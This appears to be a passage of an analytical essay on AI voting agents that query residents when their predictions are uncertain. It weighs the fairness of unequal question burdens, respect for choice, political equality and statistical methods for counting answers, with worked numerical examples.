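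The Act would also leave out many hard-to-predict people. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, and neither is a protected characteristic. A poor resident could still bring a claim, but she would have to prove that the rule put a protected group at a disadvantage and that she suffered the same disadvantage. A council might commit direct discrimination if it set a separate threshold for each group to even out the burden. Sargeant and colleagues worked with hypothetical systems, so their conclusions are predictions about what courts would decide. A claimant would need evidence from the system that asked her the questions.

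### Whether a person can ignore the question

A resident can swipe a question away, so it may be an offer rather than a burden. That depends on whether the agent then votes on its best guess or leaves her vote uncast. Suppose the agent is well calibrated and its confidence averages 60% on the decisions it asks about.

| If a resident ignores every question for a year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
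| Questions ignored | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong votes, if the agent guesses | 2 | 16 |
| Votes lost, if the agent casts none | 5 | 40 |

Either way, a member of group B is as free to ignore questions as a member of group A, but she loses eight times as much by staying silent.

How much a person loses by ignoring a question also depends on why she is hard to predict. If she has no view on a street closure, she may be content to let the agent guess. If she has a settled view that the model cannot detect, a guess could commit her vote to something she opposes. Being free to ignore questions is therefore a better answer to the objection for undecided people than for people who know what they want. If frequent questions also make people stop answering, those with settled but unusual views would lose most.

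The Saugeen Ojibway Nation learned of a quarry company's 2008 licence application only in 2011, through a zoning notice. The provincial ministry claimed that it had notified the Nation through monthly emails, each listing about 25 applications, according to OKT, the law firm that represented the Nation. One staff member handled all of the Nation's environmental matters, in a territory with more than 500 quarries. After years of dispute, the ministry approved the licence in 2016, but the court set the approval aside. Mondaq reports that the court required the government to establish that it gave notice, and held that an entry on a long list was not enough to infer this.

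A voting agent has no such constitutional duty, but the court's reasoning about notice is still useful. When a resident doesn't answer her thirty-eighth question, she may have missed it, run out of time or decided she doesn't care. A council that takes her silence as permission to guess assumes she doesn't care.

Some philosophers go further and say that such a choice is barely voluntary. A post on the philosophy blog Philosophie InDebate uses the term "epistemic extortion" for institutional projects that will affect a community and go ahead with or without its participation. Its main example is trans groups, whose members can either do the unwanted work of advising or live with whatever the institution produces without them. The post argues for a right to exit. With a voting agent, that right would be worth little unless the agent did something acceptable for people who never answer.

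### Whether payment settles the matter

Payment addresses more of the complaint than ignoring the question does. If the burden is unpaid labour that benefits someone else, an organisation can pay for it. The people with the heaviest loads often ask for payment. Osman reports that Chiefs of Ontario, which represents 133 First Nations, wants the federal government to give each First Nation $500,000 a year for consultation. Payment would also give a builder a reason to care about c. As long as questions are free to send, the builder has little incentive to improve its data on the people who answer them.

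Funding can be much less than the work requires. Tuccaro told the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples that federal funding for one round of consultation came to about $60,000 or $70,000 per First Nation, enough to hire a consultant and do little else. One federal programme has $10.1 million over three years, and officials say the tools it funds support more than 400 communities. That is around $8,400 per community a year, although the programme isn't their only source of money. The Ontario court also didn't establish a general right to funding, and the government may still refuse it in a suitable case.

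Mark Cliffe-Phillips, who directs an environmental review board in the Northwest Territories, told the senators that funding also tends to come too late, because it arrives only when a project does and communities need trained staff before then. Roy said that tight deadlines lead his community to hire lawyers and consultants at hundreds of dollars an hour. With more time and steadier funding, the community could have built its own team.

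Paying people does not make up for everything they give up to answer. Ontario Regional Chief Abram Benedict said that communities take time away from opioid crises and child welfare to take part in consultation, and he called this "the ultimate cost". A grant can pay for more staff, but the same few leaders still have to make the decisions. An individual has the same problem on a smaller scale if an AI system asks her questions while she is caring for a sick parent.

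Paying people to answer does least to relieve the burdens of giving up privacy and of not being believed. A resident who would rather not tell the council where her mother lives loses the same privacy whether or not it pays her, and the people who most need the money will find it hardest to refuse. A disabled person who has to justify her needs every year might welcome a fee, but she would still have to persuade someone who doubts her.

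## The view that hard-to-predict people are owed more questions

If the council stops sending a resident questions, her agent keeps voting on its best guess of what she thinks. When her opinions are unusual, that guess tends to match what most people think. On this view, the town owes her the extra questions because the model represents her worse than her neighbours, and her answers correct the model.

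If the town of 1,000 allowed everyone five questions a year, votes would match the wishes of group A's members more often than those of group B's. A member of group A would still settle all her doubtful votes herself. A member of group B would leave 35 of hers to the agent, and if its confidence on those averaged 60%, about 14 would go against her wishes.

This view therefore differs from the previous one partly on whether the town should equalise the number of questions or the accuracy of the votes.

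### Whether a perfect guess would be good enough

That case depends on the guesses being bad, so it would no longer apply if the model improved enough. The argument from respect would apply even if every prediction were right, because it is based on the idea that no prediction can replace a person's standing to speak for herself.

In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives three reasons why choosing matters. The first is predictive. A diner orders for himself because he is likely to pick what he will enjoy, although a friend who knows the cuisine might do better. The second is demonstrative. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present, even though she would choose a better one, because the gift then expresses what he feels about her. The third is symbolic. Where people normally decide for themselves, taking a choice away from someone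 implies that she isn't competent to make it.

A perfect preference model would remove only the first reason. If a resident cares whether her town takes in refugees, a correct vote that her agent cast while she slept doesn't express her conviction the way her own vote would.

Scanlon also thinks people can reasonably reject an institution that denies them a choice it could easily have provided under decent conditions. He notes that people resent laws made for their own good when "they merely differ from the majority in the things they value". An unusual resident whose agent kept voting as a typical resident would could have a similar grievance.

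But his account doesn't support asking about everything. He thinks it matters a great deal that people choose whom they live with, and much less that they choose what others wear. He regards the loss of choice over wearing a seat belt as trivial, and many of the town's hundred decisions may be closer in importance to seat belts than to refugees. Having a choice also matters less under poor conditions, such as when a resident gets her fortieth question on a busy evening.

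### What doctors do when a patient cannot answer

Philosophers and doctors have argued about prediction and respect in most detail over patients who have lost the capacity to decide. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) gives the example of a 70-year-old man with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics, a computer could estimate his preference from what similar people want. The usual alternative is to ask a relative, but a review cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) found that relatives guess wrong about a third of the time.

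*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposes a more personal version, in which a language model learns from the patient's own emails, posts and records. Earp and colleagues argue that one way to respect a patient's autonomy is simply to "get the right answer", meaning the choice she would have made. Some critics reply that the method matters too. A patient might object to a prediction based on her ethnicity, even a correct one, because she doesn't think her ethnicity is a reason for wanting antibiotics. Earp and colleagues think their version does better on this point because it uses what she wrote herself. A resident could make the same objection to an agent that votes for her based on her party.

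Funer and Hempeler argue that a patient's stated wishes should outrank even a highly accurate prediction, for two reasons. The first is that what she said is more direct evidence of what she wants than an inference from her records. The second would hold even if the prediction were equally good evidence. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who say that written instructions for future care are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes such instructions is making a decision, much as someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, and a prediction makes no such decision for her.

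Annoni, another critic, holds that autonomy lies in taking part in the decision as well as in reaching the right outcome. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that a prediction drawn from a patient's own words preserves a connection to her values. That defence is reasonable for a patient who can no longer speak, but weaker for one who can.

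Both sides put the patient's own word first. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), an adult patient's wishes ordinarily guide her care as long as she has the capacity to decide, and others work out what she would have wanted only after she loses it. A voting agent, however, predicts the choices of people who could answer for themselves, and the best justification for this is that they don't have time.

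### Prediction and the right to vote

The same question arises for democracy as a whole. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Hofweber's argument that voting needs a stronger defence once AI can predict what people want.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, offer one such reason. They deny that the public has a single will before anyone asks about it. What people express depends on the procedure, so a secret ballot and a public one can produce different results, and neither result is obviously the real one. They would let AI summaries of opinion guide a public debate but not settle binding decisions. They also warn that anyone who claimed to embody the people's will perfectly could silence opponents in the name of the opponents' own will.

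In a small version of this problem, a resident objects to a street closure and the council replies that her agent was 97% sure she approved. The council is using her supposed will against her, which asking her first would have avoided. But if answers depend on how people are asked, the agent's wording can influence what she says, and she isn't simply reporting a view she already held.

### Why respect alone doesn't justify unequal questions

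The argument from respect doesn't explain why the system should consult the hard-to-predict residents of group B more often than their neighbours in group A, because it gives everyone a claim to be heard. If speaking for oneself has a value that accurate prediction can't replace, the residents who miss out most are those in group A, whom the system consults only five times a year.

The permission each resident gave her agent may connect the two. If she chose to use an agent, that choice was itself an act of will, rather like a patient's written instructions. If she told it to vote for her whenever it was sure what she wanted, it has her permission to act on its confident guesses but not on the others. The agent of a hard-to-predict resident reaches the limits of that permission more often and has to go back to her. This argument works only if she chose the agent and can overrule it. If the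 council assigned one to everybody, both groups could complain that nobody asked them.

### A model of when a question is worth asking

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) is a mathematical study of the choice between asking and guessing. The chatbot in the study writes an email or plans a holiday from a short request and has to fill in what the user left out.

Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, called features. A share α of users start with one taste on all of them, and the remaining 1 − α start with the opposite taste. Each preference then flips with probability p, the noise, so that a museum lover may still want to visit one café. The chatbot knows α and p but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k of the features and guesses the rest. If B of the guesses are wrong, the user's utility, or benefit, is

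U = n − k − B.

The chatbot gets a point for each feature it guesses correctly. Asking about a feature adds nothing to the score, because the burden of answering cancels out the point for getting that feature right. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer improves the guesses about the other features.

The simplest case has no noise. Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority and there are three features. The chatbot gives everyone what the majority wants if it asks no questions. Asking one question is enough for it to learn which group the user belongs to and get the other two features right.

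| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| One question | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A chatbot that maximises the average will not ask, and the minority bears the whole loss. In general, the average is αn without a question and n − 1 with one, so asking is better when

n − 1 > αn, or equivalently (1 − α)n > 1.

With α = 0.9, asking and guessing break even at n = 10, where both average 9. At eleven features, asking averages 10 and guessing averages 9.9. This is the threshold rule from the first section in another form, with 1 − α as the doubt, n as the loss from a wrong guess and 1 as the loss from asking.

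Noise raises the break-even point because an answer then reveals less about the user's group. At 5% noise, it takes more than 20 features to justify a question. Above 10%, a single answer never changes the guess. At 15%, for example, a user who gives the minority's answer has a 61% chance of being a majority user with one unusual preference, so she would answer the question and still receive the majority's holiday. Park and colleagues found that with three or six features, asking nothing gave the best average at every level of noise. They describe minority users as "systematically under-served".

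### Caring about inequality

A designer who cares about more than the average can give extra weight to people who do badly. Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics, which adds up

U^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

over all users. Here γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 the formula is just the total, and as γ grows, a gain to someone with low utility counts for more. In the three-feature example, asking becomes the better policy once γ exceeds about 0.74. That is a mild aversion, and it is enough because the minority would otherwise get nothing.

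Real preferences don't divide neatly into two opposite groups, so the researchers also used a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree chose which kinds to ask about, and the system filled in the most likely answers for the rest. Each question subtracted 0.3 from U instead of 1, so that U = 10 − 0.3k − B.

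| Aversion to inequality (γ) | Weight of a small gain to someone with utility 4, compared with someone with utility 8 | Best number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 4 |
| 5 | 32 times as much | 9 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times as much | 10 |

The middle column, calculated from the formula, shows how strong these aversions are. The best number stayed at 4 for small values of γ.

In the theoretical model, by contrast, the best number of questions can rise at first as the designer gives more weight to the worst-off users, but it eventually falls to zero. At the extreme, the designer cares only about those users. Whenever there is noise, some users can end up with no net benefit however many questions the chatbot asks. If it asks about every feature, nobody gets a net benefit, because the burden of giving each answer equals the benefit. If it asks about only some features, a user gets no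 net benefit when all the remaining guesses are wrong, which is more likely when there are fewer guesses.

The proof gives a formula for how often that happens. With two groups of equal size, ten features and 10% noise, a chatbot that asks nothing and guesses five features each way gets every guess wrong for about 6 users in a million. Each of the first five questions doubles that number. The designer therefore asks nothing and gives everyone a compromise that hardly anyone would have chosen.

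The sushi data lead to the opposite result because each question reduces utility by less. Someone who answers all ten still has a utility of 10 − 3 = 7, so asking all the questions guarantees everyone a fairly high score.

These results still depend on how the system guesses. Each person likes exactly two of the ten kinds of sushi, so a system that asked nothing and guessed that nobody liked any of them would be wrong twice for everyone. The formula would give all 5,000 people the same score of 8, higher than the 7 they get from answering every question, even though the system would have missed everything they like. The sushi data show that concern about inequality can justify asking more questions, but I wouldn't rely on them to decide how many.

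### Who should answer the questions

In this model everyone gets the same number of questions, and each question is equally burdensome for everyone. In the three-feature example, if the town's 1,000 residents were the users, 900 would each give up one point so that the other 100 could gain two. The model therefore supports asking questions, but it gives no reason to ask the minority more of them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of a question varies from person to person in practice, and that a real system may lack the information about the distribution of preferences that theirs has.

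Their arithmetic extends to a system that asks only some people. Suppose the town can identify a pool of 200 residents, made up of the 100 in the minority and 100 who have the majority's taste, and asks only that pool.

| Who gets one question | Residents not asked | Residents asked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 for 900, 0 for 100 | None | 2.7 |
| Everybody | None | 2 for 1,000 | 2.0 |
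| The pool of 200 | 3 for 800 | 2 for 200 | 2.8 |

Asking the pool gives the highest average and leaves nobody with zero. Compared with asking everybody, it makes 800 residents better off and no one worse off. This is good support for the view that hard-to-predict people should get more questions. Yet the people in the pool still score one point less than their neighbours, and 100 of them would have scored 3 if the system had guessed that they were typical. These residents may need the questions, but answering them is still a burden that others don't share.

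The result also depends on how much a question burdens them. A guess gives someone in the pool 1.5 on average, so asking her is worthwhile only if the burden is less than 1.5. Even if it is greater, she might prefer to answer, since the guess gives her either everything or nothing.

### When more questions teach the system little

Extra questions that mainly train the model are easier to justify if the answers improve its predictions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this for moral preferences, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They compared active learning, which adapts each question to the person's earlier answers, with choosing questions at random.

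The simulated people weighed several features of each case and changed their weights partway through a series of up to 50 questions. With five features, the better of two adaptive methods usually recovered from the change and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions to refine an estimate of the person's old weights.

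The better adaptive method kept its advantage when people had steady views but sometimes made mistakes in applying them. The advantage mostly vanished when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, and it shrank when people relied on facts that the system couldn't see, as the resident whose mother is moving does.

The people in these tests were simulated and had much simpler preferences than real people. But some evidence suggests that real moral judgements are unstable. Keswani and colleagues describe a study of kidney allocation by Boestler and colleagues, in which participants answered 60 questions a day on ten days. Some questions came up repeatedly, and on certain ones people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. For many participants, the weight they gave to each feature also changed between sessions. Few people have had to decide who gets a kidney,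 so their views on that may be less settled than their views on bus routes.

The simulations compare ways of choosing questions for one person, so they don't show that a town could learn as much by picking people at random. But they weaken the case for sending someone extra questions just to train her agent. If her moral views change, last year's answer is only a prediction of what she would say today, and the question worth her time is about the decision the town is making now.

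## The view that being asked more often gives extra influence

When the town of 1,000 decides whether to close a street, about 40 of the 85 residents who answer belong to group B. A member of group A could object that group B makes up a tenth of the town but supplies nearly half the answers, and that it has this advantage only because a model couldn't predict its members. Whether she has lost anything depends on how much say the town owes each resident and how the council counts the answers.

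### An equal say

The objection starts from the ideal of equal influence. Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, defines political equality as an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. He chooses opportunity over actual influence because people can have equal power without all using it. Wodak (2023), in *Political Equality of What?*, describes this as the dominant view among philosophers. On this definition, a resident who ignores her questions has still had her opportunity, unlike a resident who never receives any.

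A chance of being asked doesn't give her that opportunity either. Viehoff distinguishes an opportunity to influence a decision from an opportunity to gain such influence. Someone who fails to register for an election has no power over the result, even though she could have registered. Similarly, a member of group A who isn't among the 45 who answer has no power over the street closure, although she had a 5% chance of being one of them. She would have that power if she could overrule her agent or answer without being asked.

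How much this matters depends on why equality is valuable. Viehoff notes that some theories treat equal power as a baseline, which the council may depart from whenever it has a good reason. The council has such a reason, because without the extra questions its system would predict more of group B's votes incorrectly. On other theories, equal power is an ideal in its own right, so group A loses something even if the council is right to ask group B more often.

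Viehoff also doubts that equal social status requires equal power. He contrasts a society of equals with a caste society, and argues that equal status rules out only inequalities of power whose justification denies people's basic moral equality. The council could probably meet that standard, since asking someone because a model can't predict her doesn't rank her above her neighbours.

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, defend a different standard, that everyone should have enough of a say. They point out that influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have, so five questions a year may not be enough if other people get more. Someone with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, and has very little power if everybody else has two. If the town asked 5% of both groups about the street closure, it would get 50 answers,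 each making up 2% of the total. When it instead asks 5% of group A and 40% of group B, each answer makes up only 1.2%. A member of group A then has less influence, even though she gets as many questions as before.

Bengtson and Nielsen also argue that a strict egalitarian should be equally content whether everybody or nobody has a vote. If a town asked no questions and let the model decide everything, its residents would have equal influence because none of them would have any.

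### A say in proportion to what is at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that, as a general rule, power over a decision "should be proportional to individual stakes" rather than equal. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests. On their view, equal votes are right for a general election, in which everyone has roughly the same amount at stake, but not for every decision. If people barely affected by the outcome can outvote those whose lives it changes, equal votes treat the second group with too little respect.

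They support this with a theorem about weighted voting. If each voter's weight equals how much the choice between two options affects her interests, and everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, then the option with the greater total benefit wins. The theorem still holds if the measure of interests gives priority to people who are badly off.

On the street closure, suppose that 40% of group A and 80% of group B are in favour. That makes 440 supporters and 560 opponents, so the proposal fails if everyone has one vote. Now suppose that each member of group A has one unit at stake and each member of group B has s units. The supporters' weights add up to 360 + 80s and the opponents' to 540 + 20s. The closure should go ahead if

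360 + 80s > 540 + 20s, or equivalently s > 3.

If group B's members live on the street and have four times as much at stake, the supporters win by 680 to 620. If group B's members have only twice as much at stake, the opponents win by 580 to 520.

Under this principle, group B's extra influence is unfair only if being hard to predict is unrelated to having more at stake. The rule for when to ask depends on the uncertainty of the model's prediction and on the loss from a wrong vote, which is close to what Brighouse and Fleurbaey mean by a stake. Their principle supports extra influence based on the loss, but not on the uncertainty. The town's decisions are all equally important, so group B is asked more often only because its members' votes are harder to predict.

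The people the system can't predict may still be those with more at stake. A wheelchair user may have unusual views on kerbs and parking, and those decisions affect her more than most people. But a resident who makes up her mind issue by issue is harder to predict than a neighbour who follows her party, and she needn't have more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that strong feelings on an issue wouldn't be enough to entitle her to more power. They also want stakes measured separately for each decision, so the wheelchair user's claim to more influence over kerbs wouldn't extend to the library's opening hours.

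Ordinary voting favours people with more at stake to some extent, because those who care little can stay at home. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's example, a 40% minority with a lot at stake wins because enough of the indifferent majority doesn't vote. Selecting people by how uncertain the model's predictions about them are doesn't have this effect, since a person's indifference may make her hard to predict and therefore more likely to be asked.

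Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes. This gives another reason why the people whom the model predicts badly may have more at stake on average, if a small gain matters more to a poor resident than to a rich one. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey that votes should be weighted, but oppose adjusting them for how well off people are. They think the weight should depend only on how much the decision affects a person's interests. Either way, the council would have to find out whom each decision affects, because its question logs record only the model's uncertainty and its estimates of importance.

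Angell and Huseby also discuss a rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. On the town's questions, a member of group A could put a fifth of her power behind each answer and a member of group B only a fortieth, so an answer from group A would count eight times as much as one from group B.

### Three ways to count the same answers

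The council can estimate the whole town's support from the answers it receives in several ways. On the street closure, it expects 45 answers from group A, of which 18 are in favour, and 40 from group B, of which 32 are in favour. Suppose the model predicts 40% support in both groups, which is right for group A and far too low for group B.

| Counting rule | Supporters counted in group A | Supporters counted in group B | Reported support |
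|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 18 of 45 | 32 of 40 | 58.8% |
| Imputation | 360 of 900 | 56 of 100 | 41.6% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 360 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 44.0% |
| True support | 360 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 44.0% |

Pooling counts every answer equally, regardless of how likely each person was to be asked. It turns 44% support for the closure into almost 59%, so the street closes against the wishes of most residents. This result is the strongest evidence for the objection. The error equals group B's excess share of the answers multiplied by the gap between the groups' opinions. Group B supplies 47% of the answers instead of 10%, and the groups' opinions are 40 points apart, so the error is about 15 points. Pooling would cause no error if both groups supported the closure at the same rate.

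Imputation uses the model's prediction as the answer for anyone the system didn't ask. The 60 members of group B who weren't asked include 48 supporters, but the model predicts only 24. Group B therefore has too little influence over the result, even though its members get eight times as many questions as group A's.

Inverse-probability weighting divides each answer by the chance that the system would ask that person. A member of group A has a 5% chance of being asked, so her answer counts as 1/0.05 = 20 residents. A member of group B has a 40% chance, so her answer counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The 18 supporters in group A then count as 360 and the 32 in group B as 80, which gives the true total of 440.

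Weighting works only if the residents who answer are typical of those they represent. A strict threshold makes that unlikely, because it selects every resident whose answer the model can't predict confidently and nobody else. The 5% is then an average over the year's decisions, not each resident's random chance of being asked about this one. The 45 members of group A who answer about the street might be those with unusual views on traffic, and weighting would also count each of their answers for 19 neighbours with ordinary views. No weight can represent people who have no chance of being asked, so the council would have to include some randomly chosen residents whose answers the model can predict confidently. People who are asked but don't answer cause a similar gap.

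### How active statistical inference uses predictions and answers together

The council doesn't have to choose between the model's predictions and the weighted answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a method that fills in predictions for everybody and then uses the answers to correct them. For an average such as the share of residents in favour, their estimate is

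(1/n) Σ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ].

The sum runs over all n residents. For resident i, fᵢ is the model's prediction and Yᵢ is her real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). The term ξᵢ is 1 if the system asks her and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is her selection probability. If the system doesn't ask her, only the prediction remains. If it does, the formula takes the gap between her answer and the prediction and multiplies it by her weight.

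In the town, f is 0.4 for everyone, so the predictions alone add up to 400 supporters. In group A, 18 answers are 0.6 above the prediction and 27 are 0.4 below it, so the corrections cancel out. In group B, 32 answers are 0.6 above and 8 are 0.4 below, so the corrections add up to 16, and the weight of 2.5 raises this to 40. The total is 440 supporters, or 44%.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the council could repeat the selection many times. Over many repetitions, a member of group A answers 5% of the time and her correction has a weight of 20, so the multiplier ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 0.05 × 20 = 1. The whole term for her then averages

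fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) = Yᵢ.

The prediction cancels out on average, so a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it towards either side. The model can learn from answers as they arrive, as long as the system fixes each person's prediction and selection probability before it receives her answer.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on several datasets, including a survey of how Americans rated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. They report that it can match the accuracy of a conventional random sample with over 80% fewer answers.

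The savings depend on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a resident favours the closure, but the model is so confident she opposes it that the system gives her a 1% chance of being asked. If she is asked, her correction has a weight of 100 and moves the town's estimate by ten points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show this problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using a model they trained on very little data from a post-election survey. Selecting people by that model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates of a candidate's approval than selecting them at random.

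### Which people an efficient survey would ask

Zrnic and Candès also work out which selection probabilities make the estimate most precise. Let eᵢ be the typical size of the model's error for resident i, calculated as the square root of her average squared error. The only part of the estimate's variance that depends on the selection probabilities is proportional to

Σ eᵢ²/πᵢ.

The council has a fixed number of questions, so it can raise one resident's probability only by lowering another's. A small increase in πᵢ reduces the sum at a rate of eᵢ²/πᵢ². If this rate were higher for one resident than for another, the council could improve the estimate by moving some probability to her. In the best design, the rate is therefore the same for everyone, and so is eᵢ/πᵢ. This means the council should select each resident with probability proportional to the model's expected error for that resident.

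For yes-or-no votes, this seems to justify sending group B more questions, but not as many more as the error rates suggest. Suppose the model guesses yes or no for each resident and is wrong about 5% of group A and 45% of group B. A wrong guess has a squared error of 1 and a right one has 0, so e is the square root of the error rate, or about 0.22 for group A and 0.67 for group B. The most efficient design is therefore to ask members of group B three times as often as members of group A, even though the model is wrong about them nine times as often.

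| How the council uses its 8,500 questions | Questions per member of A | Questions per member of B | Standard error of the town's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3.1 points |
| Most efficient design | 7.1 | 21.3 | 2.8 points |
| The town's present shares | 5 | 40 | 3.0 points |

These figures assume that the system chooses people at random within each group. Treating everyone alike is only 0.3 points less precise than the best design, and the town's present shares are hardly better than equal ones. If the council wants only an accurate total, it has no good reason to send group B's members 40 questions a year each, so any justification has to concern those members' own votes.

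For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler rule that selects each person with probability proportional to the model's estimated chance of being wrong. With these error rates, the system would ask members of group B nine times as often, which is close to the town's present pattern. A designer who adopted this rule as a convenient approximation could end up asking group B much more often than the most precise estimate requires.

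Under any of these designs, weighting gives residents equal influence on average. Each resident's weight is one divided by her chance of answering, so over many decisions she counts an average of once per decision.

People are asked as many questions as before, but each answer from group B now counts an eighth as much as one from group A, the same ratio as under Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal. Correct weighting resolves the complaint about extra influence but not the one about extra work, and it may make that work harder to bear. A resident who reads that her answer counts 2.5 and her neighbour's counts 20 could easily feel insulted unless the council explains that the weights show how many people each answer represents.

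### When each agent casts one vote

The question of weights doesn't arise with Buterin's voting agents, because each owner has one vote, and asking the owner changes its accuracy but not how much it counts. The agent uses its owner's answer if it has one and its own prediction otherwise, so the total is the same as under imputation.

On the street closure, recorded support would be 40% if the agents asked nobody, 41.6% with the town's present shares, and the true 44% if the agents asked every member of group B. If the council cut group B's selection probability to 5% to match group A's, recorded support would fall to 40.2%. In this case, the extra questions correct part of a bias against group B, so removing them to equalize influence would make the result less equal.

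Being asked more often could still give group B an advantage if the model were well calibrated in both groups. Suppose that every vote the agents cast without asking has a 95% chance of being right. A member of group A has 95 such votes a year and can expect 4.75 to be wrong. A member of group B settles more of her votes herself, so she has only 60 such votes and can expect 3 to be wrong. Members of group A could then fairly complain that the system represents them slightly less accurately.

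The advantage disappears if the agents are wrong about more than 8% of the votes they cast for group B without asking, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that confident errors can be much more common than that in some groups.

The council shouldn't weight these votes to correct either group's disadvantage. The weights of 20 and 2.5 let the residents who answer represent those who don't, but here everyone already has a vote. Applying the weights would count some residents' votes eight times as much as others'.

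### Advantages that weighting leaves in place

Even when every resident's vote counts equally, people who are asked more often can gain influence in other ways, such as by having more up-to-date votes. Suppose the council learns a week before the decision that closing the street would delay ambulances, and includes this in its question. The news can then reach 40% of group B but only 5% of group A before the vote. Everyone else's agent votes based on its owner's earlier views, unless the model can predict how the owner would have reacted to the news.

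People would also learn about the town from the questions, because Buterin's agents would send the relevant context with each one. A member of group B would read 40 of these briefings a year, while her neighbour would read 5. After a few years she might know far more than her neighbour about the council's budget and speak more persuasively at public meetings.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would accept that kind of influence, because they think it legitimate to sway a decision by giving reasons that other people hear, consider and accept. A resident who persuades a meeting has changed what her neighbours want, and they still cast their own votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for knowledgeable people, including John Stuart Mill's proposal to give them to the educated, because expertise gives nobody a right to decide for others.

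The case is different if she gives her reasons only to the system. Suppose the council's staff read residents' reasons for their answers and redraft the street closure in response. Nearly half of those reasons would come from group B, and nobody in group A would have a chance to reply. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count direct access to a decision as formal power, which they argue should be proportional to stakes. The council could avoid the problem by publishing the reasons without names before it changed the proposal, but some residents would then withhold theirs.

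Being asked also gives a person a chance to reconsider. A resident who has voted against new cycle lanes ten times may have changed her mind since her daughter started cycling to school. If the model still predicts her opposition with high confidence, her agent will keep voting against them without asking her, while a neighbour whose votes are harder to predict gets to choose each time. Group A's members are easy to predict partly because they have voted consistently, and the system may keep voting the same way for them for longer than they would like.

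Finally, the answers can shape the model. If one model serves the whole town and learns equally from every answer, 47% of its new training data comes from group B. Its predictions for group A could drift towards group B's opinions if it can't tell the groups apart. Weighting the votes on one decision correctly wouldn't prevent this, though the builder could apply similar weights in training.

### Appearing unpredictable on purpose

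If being asked more often gives people extra influence, they have a reason to seem harder to predict than they are. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, study a similar problem in economics experiments, where participants' early answers determine which questions they get later. They show that a participant who understands the procedure can gain by answering dishonestly.

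One of their examples can be told as two bets on the weather. Bob thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and the experimenter, Alice, wants to find out what he believes. First she offers him a choice between a bet that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If he picks rain, she concludes that he thinks rain is likely and lowers the payout on the next rain bet to $0.75. If he picks dry, the next rain bet pays $1.50. She then pays out one of his two bets, chosen at random.

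| Bob's first choice | Average value of the first bet | Average value of a second bet on rain | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, which is honest | $0.70 | $0.525 | $0.61 |
| Dry, which is dishonest | $0.30 | $1.05 | $0.675 |

Bob earns about 10% more by lying, and Alice draws the wrong conclusion about his beliefs.

Echenique and Prasad also show that a careful design can solve the problem. In another experiment, Alice raises a sure payment until Bob prefers it to a lottery, and Bob holds out for more than the lottery is worth to him. Under fairly mild assumptions, people who value the lottery more also hold out for more, so Alice can infer his true value from his answer. Alternatively, she can change the payment so that it depends only on his final decision and he does best by answering honestly. She can then halve the range of possible values with each question, so about ten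 questions are enough to find his value to within a thousandth of the original range.

Voting has the same weakness. Conitzer and Sandholm found in *Vote Elicitation* that collecting votes step by step gives voters extra opportunities to manipulate the result, and that restricting how the votes are collected can remove these extra opportunities. For example, if a system asks more people only while a result is in doubt, a resident who is asked can infer that her answer could be decisive.

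In the town, people have the strongest incentive to look unpredictable when answers are pooled. Suppose that 100 of group A's opponents of the street closure make themselves look as unpredictable as group B, perhaps by giving random answers on matters they don't care about. The system now expects 40 answers from them instead of 5. The total becomes 50 in favour and 70 against, and reported support falls from 58.8% to 41.7%, although nobody has changed their mind. With inverse-probability weighting, reported support stays at 44%, because each of these opponents' answers now has a weight of 2.5 instead of 20. Weighting therefore removes the incentive to look unpredictable, provided that the council knows the new selection probabilities.

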